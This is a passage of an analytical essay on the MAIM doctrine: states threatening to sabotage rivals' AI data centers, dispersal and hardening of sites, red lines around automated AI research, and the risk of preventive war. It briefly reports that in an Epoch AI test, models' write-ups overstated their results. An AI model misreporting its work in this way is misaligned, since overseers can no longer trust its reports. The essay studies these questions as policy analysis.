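*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that, in simulations with two and eight data centers, its method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training to keep the chips busy. A new site could also join without stopping the others, as long as sending it a copy of the model took no more than about six training steps. This is the paper's most relevant result for sabotage, because a developer that lost one data center could bring in another while the rest kept working. In another experiment,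 a model was trained with eight groups of chips over whatever bandwidth was available, which the paper presents as evidence that a developer could collect spare chips from several regions. The paper describes the comparison with ordinary training as somewhat contrived, because a serious project would reserve enough bandwidth in advance.

These results suggest that dispersal is feasible, but they don't show how large its drawbacks would be for frontier models. A leading model may have a hundred times more parameters than the largest one tested in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, and even a small loss of quality could matter a great deal to a state racing to build the best model.

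Dispersing chips might be worthwhile even if it moderately reduces efficiency. Suppose a project spreads its chips over ten equal sites and loses 10% of its efficiency, so that a 100-day run takes 111 days. If an attacker disables three of the sites at the start, the run takes 159 days. If the project had only one site and an attacker disabled it, the run would stop until the project repaired or replaced that site.

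Dispersal protects much better against bombs than against hackers. All the sites run the same software and feed changes into one model, so an intruder at the least secure site might corrupt the work of the others. More sites also mean more staff, suppliers and buildings to check.

An intelligence recursion would be easier to disperse than a training run, because most of its chips would be doing inference. Training the new models would still favor large sites, at least for now. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may eventually need less centralization, and suggest having AI systems carry out inspections at that point.

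### Remote sites and exposed allies

Location is another form of protection. Remote sites are better suited to training models than to serving customers, because users get faster answers from a nearby data center but don't care where the developer trained the model. A remote site may also have its own power plant, which many American developers now build anyway to avoid waiting for a grid connection. An attack on that plant would not black out a city, but the data center would have few other sources of power.

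Hendrycks and colleagues favor remote sites to spare civilians, not to protect the data centers. Bombing a site in an empty desert is politically easier because the attacker expects fewer deaths and less outrage. Supporters of MAIM accept this because it makes the threat more believable and an actual attack less terrible. A developer that cared only about its project's survival might therefore prefer to build in a suburb.

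Sites in allied countries offer land, energy and money, but some are much closer to hostile forces. The UAE–US AI Campus, which the Emirati company G42 leads with American partners, was originally planned to cover 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi and use 5 gigawatts of power. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named the campus's first phase as a possible target and showed a map of its location, which was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

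By September, four people briefed on the plans expected the campus to become a network of data centers across the country, some underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The Straits Times reports that nobody could say how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule. Splitting the campus would make it harder to destroy, but every part would still be within range of Iranian drones.

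The threat has not stopped construction. Fattah and colleagues report that the developer still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026, and that Saudi Arabia's Humain was going ahead with plans for more than six gigawatts. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about such projects and failed. Foreign partners may be more cautious than Gulf governments. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western technology companies.

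Brookings adds two risks of placing data centers abroad that hardening can't reduce. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates, and a country that holds much of America's AI capacity could use it as leverage in a dispute. Foreign sites could provide useful reserve capacity, but they would be poorly suited to a project on which the United States was staking its security. They would also be a tempting target for a rival that wanted to damage American AI without attacking American soil.

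### The ABM Treaty analogy

Even if protection works partly, Hendrycks and colleagues think states should do without it. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defenses against each other's missiles. A country with a good missile shield might have thought it could attack first and survive the weakened response, so both sides accepted that they would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states similarly reach formal understandings not to fortify huge data centers. They consider such fortification impractical anyway, but they fear that even a rumor of it could convince rivals that a bid for dominance had begun.

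The details of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty complicate the comparison with data centers. The treaty restricted the defense of cities but left both sides free to bury missiles in hardened silos, hide them in submarines and spread them over large areas. It also permitted a limited defense of missile silos, and the United States built one in North Dakota. Cold War stability required that weapons be protected while populations remained vulnerable. Whether data centers should be vulnerable therefore depends on whether they are more like cities or missiles.

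Cities and missiles are both imperfect analogies for data centers. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), data centers resemble cities because each side holds the other's at risk, but a data center might also produce the advantage that its owner's rivals fear. A missile that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate, whereas an AI project that survives might let its owner win outright, so the case for protecting missiles does not automatically apply to AI projects.

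### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to launch one. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure, with enough redundancy to keep working after an attack. The United States would also preserve its ability to retaliate by a wide range of means, keep up in AI development, watch rivals closely and prepare society for accidents and misuse.

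Mazarr pairs this with reassurance. The United States and China would formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar for the transition to AGI, or AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever leads the race to AGI, rather than to win or slow that race. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog review, lists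 hardening, redundancy and dispersal among the strategy's measures and doubts the claim that they would be relatively cheap.

These proposals make most sense if AI advances gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with military benefits that take years to appear. A country that survives each shock can then catch up. If an intelligence recursion produced a decisive lead within months, surviving intact would do little to help a country that had fallen behind. The unsigned review makes this objection to AGI Rideout, suggesting that riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance".

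Pledges not to attack data centers have a related weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. A pledge not to attack does not provide that assurance. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably break the pledge, and it could secretly prepare a cyberattack while the pledge was in force.

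### Whether protection makes an attack less likely

The main argument for protecting data centers is that a rival gains nothing from an attack that fails. But protection can also make the rival more suspicious of the project. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is a bid for dominance and an 80% chance that sabotage would stop it. An attack then has an 8% chance of preventing such a bid. If fortification halves sabotage's chance of success to 40% and leaves the rival's suspicion unchanged, the chance of preventing a bid falls to 4%. If fortification also convinces the rival that the chance of a bid is 30%, that figure rises to 12%, which makes an attack more attractive than it was before.

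Although the numbers are invented, the form of protection seems to matter as much as its strength. Companies keep backups, use several sites and install spare cooling for commercial reasons, so these precautions reveal little about a government's intentions. A secret complex under a mountain, full of the country's best chips and closed to inspectors, would alarm any intelligence service that discovered it. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* warns that Beijing could interpret even defensive American measures as preparation for a breakout.

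A bunker takes years to build and gives no protection until it is finished, so a rival that expects to lose its chance to act has a reason to do so during construction. Dispersing work among existing data centers avoids this long, visible construction period.

Protection may also change how a rival attacks. If good cyber security prevents covert sabotage, the rival's next option is to bomb the data center. If the chips are buried too deep to bomb, Hendrycks and colleagues note that states could threaten assets unrelated to AI long before the site opens. At that point a rival might decide the risk was too great and stop, as advocates of resilience hope, but one that still felt it had to act would have only the more violent options left.

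## Red lines and whether the threat would deter

Sabotage may slow a project down, but the threat of sabotage deters only if a government that could race for superintelligence considers what its rivals might do and decides not to try.

David Abecassis of MIRI turned general research on deterrence, including work by RAND's Michael Mazarr, into a checklist for judging such a threat. For it to work, seven things have to be true:

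1. A state can't do what its rivals fear without crossing the red line.
2. The rivals can tell when it crosses.
3. The rivals can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The state believes they are able to carry out their threat.
5. The state believes they are willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state could gain.
7. The state's leaders weigh costs and benefits when they decide.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is a large-scale attack, which China would have to launch to seize the island and which everyone would see. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but it is clear what counts as an invasion. Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that it has no comparable red line.

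### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks considers the most credible path to superintelligence. If he is right, a state would struggle to reach superintelligence without crossing this line, though it might do so by keeping human researchers in charge throughout.

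A laboratory can approach a recursion gradually, which makes it harder to deter. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. AI already helps researchers work faster, and he expects the speed-up to grow smoothly with each new model.

Evidence from October 2026 shows how hard it would be to locate the red line. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The same month, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's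 gain, and Claude Fable 5 just 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had prior exposure to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

By these measures, AI research was well short of full autonomy. But an intelligence agency that learned only that AI wrote most of a laboratory's code might conclude that full autonomy was close. The models' write-ups in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results, so a spy who stole them would have overestimated the models' abilities.

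Nor is it obvious how far the 88% would have to fall before a rival was entitled to act. Taken literally, "fully autonomous" means zero, and a company could stay above zero indefinitely by having someone approve each change. A simple calculation shows why the literal definition is dangerous. If people remain necessary for a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast. At 50% the limit is twice the original speed, at 10% it is ten times, and at 1% it is a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come after people had already become a small part of the process, when an outsider would find further changes hardest to see. (The 88% can't go straight into this formula, because a brief instruction from an engineer may count as steering.)

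Many companies' plans would also cross this line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive on turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Chinese companies now talk in similar terms. *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post by jacquesthibs, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

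### How long a rival would have to react

A threat tied to recursion works only if the rival has time to respond. Abecassis worries that a country could move very quickly from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software without supervision, to a decisive one, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. His essay gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. They answer that, in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

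According to Delaney, MAIM fits best when a recursion takes months or a few years. If progress is faster, China may not notice before it is too late, and if it is slower, the United States may never pull far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

Even a recursion lasting several months might leave little time for a gradual response. Suppose a rival needs four weeks to notice the recursion and two weeks to confirm it and decide what to do. It then tries three increasingly severe kinds of sabotage, waiting three weeks after each to see whether the developer stops. This takes 15 weeks. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has plenty of time. If it takes four months, the rival runs through its options just before the project finishes, and if it takes three weeks, the project finishes before the rival notices. Successful sabotage would slow the recursion, but a government that expected a short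 one would be tempted to skip the milder steps.

Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts. Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case if progress continues at its recent pace, since the companies' own figures show no sudden acceleration. But a defense ministry that has to plan for the fastest plausible case can take little reassurance from their argument.

### Drawing the line earlier

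A state could gain time by objecting to dangerous abilities before anyone used them for a recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three critical ones: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis sees several problems with this. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and a ban on AI research ability would catch much ordinary progress. A model can also become much more capable after its main training, through further training or software that lets it act as an agent. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, and a foreign government would be trying to judge all this from a distance.

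He would prefer a line that outsiders can see, at advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centers. Attacking these would also do more to prevent advanced AI. His version of deterrence would stop states from developing advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM would let them develop it up to a dangerous point.

He acknowledges that a limit on large data centers would delay some of AI's other benefits. The delay could be significant, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also be used to run chatbots, write software or help with medical research. The limit would hold back all of these uses, whether or not anyone was planning a recursion.

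Existing data centers create another difficulty. If the limit were 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, all five of the largest American sites listed earlier would already exceed it, as would the Chinese campus at Ulanqab. Rivals would then have to persuade the United States to shut down expensive, working facilities, which is usually much harder than persuading a government not to build them. A limit of three million would spare every known site for now. But Colossus 2 already has nearly 1.5 million, and if the record keeps doubling every seven months, some site would reach the limit after about one more doubling. Better algorithms would also let developers do more below any fixed limit.

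Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could use better transparency measures to commit to earlier red lines with a wider safety margin. That concedes a good deal to Abecassis, but those lines would depend on inspections that do not yet exist. Abecassis's limit on the number of chips at a site needs less inspection than a limit on abilities, so it could start sooner if governments were willing to accept the burden.

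Two of his colleagues at the institute are also cautious about relying on sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which threats of sabotage keep AI development slow, and say it is unclear how stable that world would be. They think it would last only while states could see each other's projects well and had good ways to disrupt them. Both conditions are probably met today, when leading models need many thousands of chips, but either could change. They prefer an international system that could halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

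### Whether a vague threat can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a threat needs an exact trigger. American generals have indicated they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often require people to be "reasonable" without defining the word exactly, and people still adjust their behavior. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would be.

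These examples show that a threat can work without a precise threshold. In the military cases, however, everyone recognizes the act as hostile, and the only uncertainty is how severe it must be to trigger a response. AI research is a normal commercial activity, and a company may not realize that its latest improvement looks threatening. Courts also decide case by case what counts as reasonable and publish their reasons, but two rival governments have no such judge. The safety of the power grid is also weak evidence of deterrence, because a rival may have had no reason to attack it in peacetime.

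American policy on Taiwan suggests a better way to use ambiguity, in which a state is vague about its response but fairly clear about what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They say that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work and that states should keep clarifying their expectations through talks. The United States and China have at least made such talks possible. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

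If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would use early sabotage as a warning. They argue that a rival who responded by fortifying its project and rejecting negotiations would confirm its hostile intentions. This is too strong, because almost any organization that discovers saboteurs will improve its security. Fortification is therefore weak evidence of what the rival was planning before the attack. A refusal to negotiate would be somewhat better evidence.

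### Whether rivals would carry out the threat

A rival must also seem able and willing to act. There is stronger evidence that sabotage can delay a project than that it can stop one. Abecassis notes that deterrence by denial, when it works, is usually more stable than deterrence by punishment, but that it may not discourage a determined state unless failure is almost certain.

Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM shares them. Several of the differences they find concern visibility and red lines, and another concerns attribution. A nuclear attack has an obvious source, but an AI-enabled attack could imitate another country's code and communications, and an autonomous swarm might have no identifiable operator. As mentioned earlier, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution.

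Wildeford and Delaney worry about identifying who has used a finished AI as a weapon, while Hendrycks and Khoja discuss identifying who has sabotaged an unfinished one. Wildeford and Delaney's concern does little to weaken the case for MAIM, because a state that acts before the AI is finished already knows whose data center it is targeting.

The arguments about retaliation are more evenly matched. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could count on its counterattack surviving and succeeding, as it can under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM relies on acting early. Acting early removes the worry about survival but makes the doubt about success more important. A nuclear counterattack only has to cause terrible damage somewhere in the attacker's country, whereas sabotage has to stop one particular project.

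A developer's government can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney interpret the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that ambiguity deters. But if the threat of nuclear retaliation has protected the power grid, it may also protect data centers from sabotage. A small intrusion that nobody can trace would probably not provoke such a response, so rivals are most likely to carry out the attacks that do the least to stop a project.

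Current norms are another obstacle. Governments see training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data center as outrageous, although Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal. In the RAND paper discussed earlier, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

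Norms can change that much, but nuclear deterrence became accepted only after the world had seen what nuclear weapons do. Under MAIM, governments would have to accept attacks on civilian businesses before anyone has seen superintelligence. Third countries would accept the self-defense argument only if they saw evidence of a bid for dominance, and such a bid is hard to recognize.

### The cost of stopping

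Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also object that halting AI development would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". A state would lose its program whether it halted or was attacked, but it might keep the program by racing, so the threat gives it no reason to stop.

The objection depends on what a state can keep if it holds back. Suppose lasting dominance is worth 1,000 to a government and its ordinary AI industry is worth 100. If the government races, it has a probability *p* of winning the 1,000, and otherwise sabotage leaves it with nothing.

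| What the government expects if it holds back | Racing is worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| It loses its whole AI industry | 0% |
| It keeps its AI industry | 10% |
| It has a 50% chance of keeping its AI industry | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and a larger prize lowers the thresholds. If dominance were worth 10,000, a government sure of keeping its industry would still race with any chance above 1%.

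The RAND objection is therefore correct for a threat against AI development in general but weaker against MAIM as proposed, which would let states go on developing AI as long as they avoided a rush for dominance. This answer requires a clear line. Vague threats may still frighten a government, but if it can't tell where the line is, it can't be sure that holding back will protect its industry, and the last row shows that this uncertainty makes racing more attractive.

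Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on another reply, that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Sabotage would slow that state down, and protecting its data centers would take money from research. Threats aimed specifically at recursion could also steer it towards safer methods. All of this may be true, but the first two benefits come from obstructing a rival that the threat has failed to deter. Only the third is deterrence, and it works only if the safer methods are exempt from sabotage.

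Abecassis expects that the threat of delay alone would not deter a state when success would bring permanent security and the alternative may be subjugation. Its rivals would then have to threaten more than the AI project, and he considers that much more dangerous. In MAIM's favor, he notes that governments often dislike risk, so the likely loss of a huge investment might stop them even when the average outcome favors trying.

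Private companies, rather than the threatened governments, do most of the work on AI projects, so a government can let a race continue by doing nothing. Abecassis thinks leaders might hesitate to restrain their companies for fear of losing any chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney add that voters and politicians could see any concession as giving in to blackmail, although opposition to war might make them more willing to concede. So even leaders who weigh the consequences carefully might respond to the threat by leaving their companies alone.

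### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney tried to put a number on the descriptive version of MAIM. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which he gives about 70%. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months, at about 60%. If that happens too, the United States backs down to avoid a world war, again at about 60%. Multiplying these gives:

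0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

He takes this to mean a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. Modest disagreements about the claims lead to very different estimates.

| Chance given to each claim | Result |
|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 6% |
| 70%, 60%, 60% (Delaney) | 25% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 32% |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 51% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 73% |

If each of the three claims is 80% likely, the chance that all three hold is about 50%, and slight doubt about each can make the whole argument seem very unlikely. One reader of Delaney's essay suggested 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, but was counting persistent low-level sabotage, which might not cause a six-month delay.

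Delaney's calculation doesn't quite match its conclusion. The second claim is true only if China's attacks cause a six-month delay, so the first two figures are enough to give a 42% chance of such a delay (0.7 × 0.6). Including the chance that the United States backs down gives the lower probability that sabotage works and the United States also gives in.

The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. If American leaders expected effective attacks and quietly decided not to race, China would never have to attack, and the second claim would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney recognizes that these expectations affect one another, but the multiplication can't account for this case. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate of the chance that sabotage would force a slowdown, made by someone who takes the theory seriously.

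His reasons are more informative than the total. China can watch American projects closely and has little reason to trust promises about what the United States would do with overwhelming power. But its leaders might see less need to sabotage an American model if they expect to catch up quickly by stealing it. China's chip shortage makes catching up this way harder, since a stolen model is less useful if China can run fewer copies of it. American leaders might also dismiss Chinese threats, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

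### How China's leaders see AGI

Delaney's first claim is true only if China's leaders believe that American superintelligence could remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. The evidence on their views is mixed, and much of it concerns whether China wants AGI rather than whether it fears a rival's.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organization, argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy and traces the interest to a 2017 state plan. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a skeptic and a believer. The skeptic says that an early AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million,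 spread over dozens of small research projects. The believer responds by citing a 2023 Politburo statement that stressed developing AGI.

Stokes's report for CNAS does not choose between these positions. It considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically give either country dominance, because a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power.

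China may also have a different idea of how AGI will arrive. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) describes a nationwide effort to reach it through robots, drones and vehicles that learn from the physical world, alongside language models. If Chinese officials expect the breakthrough to come from robots, they may not see automated research in an American data center as an emergency until it is well under way. This difference in expectations may not last, however. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says the idea that machines could improve themselves to human-level intelligence is not uniquely American.

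*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, gave more direct evidence of fear in November 2026, when it warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down. The warning concerns AI escaping human control, not the United States using AI to dominate China. Either fear could lead China to sabotage an American project, but a government worried about losing control would also have a reason to stop its own recursion, which could make a mutual slowdown easier to negotiate.

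Chinese reactions to talk of strikes reveal less about private thinking. After Stokes's report appeared, the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea of attacking Chinese data centers utterly reckless. The article describes the data centers as civilian infrastructure and says technological competition is no reason to declare war. Nothing in it suggests that China accepts a system of mutual sabotage, but a government preparing for one would have good reason to encourage the same public outrage.

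Delaney's 70% seems somewhat high as a description of what China's leaders believed in late 2026, but more reasonable as a forecast. As one of his readers pointed out, senior officials who are not AI specialists may keep hearing from confident technology executives that China is only slightly behind. A dramatic demonstration of American AI could change their minds quickly.

Chinese officials' beliefs also matter for American threats. If they regard automated research as ordinary engineering, a company such as Zhipu could cross a line that Washington considered obvious, and Beijing might not understand why its data centers had started to fail.

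## Escalation, misjudgment and preventive war

A government might start a war over AI because it believes waiting is more dangerous than attacking, or because it misreads its rival's actions. Both are more likely when each side is prepared to sabotage the other and is watching it for signs of a breakthrough.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that a rival is close to dominance, *q* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *C* the cost of attacking. On average, an attack prevents a loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so a government gains by attacking when:

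*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 20%, and one that works half the time is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 40%. The table also includes a covert operation with a low *C* and a strike with a 2% risk of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 1,000. That risk raises the strike's *C* by 20.

| Kind of attack | *C* | Attack always works | Attack works half the time |
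|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Strike | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Strike with a 2% risk of nuclear war | 40 | 40% | 80% |

On these invented numbers, a faint suspicion is enough to justify covert sabotage, while even a small risk of nuclear war makes bombing hard to justify. The rule would also justify acting on an alarm that is correct only 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, if the strike were sure to work. Seven in ten such strikes would hit a harmless project.

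The rule assumes that a successful attack stops the rival for good. Most sabotage would only delay a project, so it would prevent less than the full loss. The rule also counts an attack as equally harmful whether or not the suspicion was correct, although attacking a harmless project might turn a cautious rival into one that races. It leaves out negotiation and how a rival that expects an attack might respond, such as by hiding its work or attacking first.

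The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If *p* is 30% and an attack today would work nine times in ten, attacking is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 − 20, or 7. A government that could wait until it knew the truth would attack only in the 30% of cases where the danger was real. If its attack would still work nine times in ten, waiting is worth 0.3 × (90 − 20), or 21. Attacking at once is better only if the delay would cut the chance of success below about 43%. The pressure to attack early therefore comes mostly from fear that the opportunity will soon disappear, perhaps because the rival has nearly finished a bunker.

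### The hair-trigger warning

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who criticized MAIM in 2025, think it would create this fear on both sides. Neither government would know when the other's project had become dangerous, so each would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and often misread what it saw. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", according to a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

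Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. This possibility would give the developer a reason to work quickly and in secret, and its rival a reason to attack before it had conclusive evidence.

He does not think either government sees the race this way yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese officials describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. A hair trigger would require leaders to believe a sudden and decisive advantage was coming.

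*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on what would make a race to AGI dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's abilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage considers speed itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state which thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might feel an "imperative to strike first". Kreps's remedy seems to depend more on openness than on speed, since a fast, secret race would give rivals less time and no more information.

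James Fearon doubts that AGI could ever disarm a nuclear power. No state could test such an attack under real conditions beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off any network. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that even if such a first strike is technically impossible, a government's belief that its rival is about to achieve one can still cause a war.

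Exercises provide a little evidence about how such beliefs affect decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes resort to military action against the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage from AGI recommended a more aggressive American response. This response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, which give officials time to notice a mistake. Players may be bolder than real ministers because they face no real consequences.

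### Which side would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework of factors that affect the likelihood of preventive war and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They found war unlikely in all three, but a state seemed more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM's advocates, by contrast, mostly imagine a lagging state sabotaging the leader.

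RAND published the research under a new title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This version compares preserving a monopoly with preventing one in terms of preventive "attacks" instead of preventive war. A state could sabotage a data center without starting a war, so sabotage could be common even if war is unlikely.

Under the decision rule, a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than a state that is behind. It would know what AGI could do, so it would be surer of what it stood to lose. It might also have less to fear from retaliation, and better cyberweapons, which would make an attack more likely to succeed. A state that was behind would have to guess how close its rival was and then attack a stronger opponent. These judgments about imagined scenarios are untested because there has never been an AGI monopoly.

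According to a passage of the paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The case for MAIM rests on much the same beliefs, so persuading a government to take MAIM seriously may also make it more willing to attack.

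### Strikes on nuclear programs

Governments have faced similar choices about their rivals' nuclear programs.

| Year | Program | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | China | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | China tested a bomb that October |
| 1969 | China | Soviet officials hinted at a strike during a border conflict but held back | Talks eased the crisis |
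| 1981 | Iraq | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq continued in secret |
| 1994 | North Korea | The United States considered a strike, then negotiated a freeze | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| 2003 | Iraq | The United States invaded, partly over suspected weapons programs | Inspectors found no active nuclear program |
| 2007 | Syria | Israel bombed a suspected reactor | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
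| 2025 | Iran | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles in response, and a wider war began in 2026 |

The Syrian case is the most encouraging for supporters of sabotage, but it also shows how hard it is to infer a facility's purpose. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel, which felt more threatened, bombed it and kept quiet about its role for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would sometimes want its rival to know who was objecting, and would then lose this benefit of silence.

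Like a large data center, Osirak was a single, conspicuous target. After losing it, Iraq pursued other routes to a bomb that were harder for outsiders to see, and inspectors discovered the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI developer might likewise respond to an attack by dispersing its chips.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the clearest case of misjudgment. American leaders acted on badly wrong intelligence even though inspectors had spent years searching the country, and data centers have had no such inspections.

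None of the attackers in these cases struck a country that already had nuclear weapons. China had a small arsenal by 1969, and the Soviet Union, though far stronger, held back. The United States and China both have large arsenals today, which makes open bombing much less likely than the Middle Eastern cases suggest. These cases are weaker evidence about cyberattacks that nobody admits to. The United States could also tolerate the result of sparing China's nuclear program in 1964, because China's first bomb did not allow it to dominate anyone. That precedent would do little to reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to bring permanent domination.

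### Does a sabotage doctrine add to the danger?

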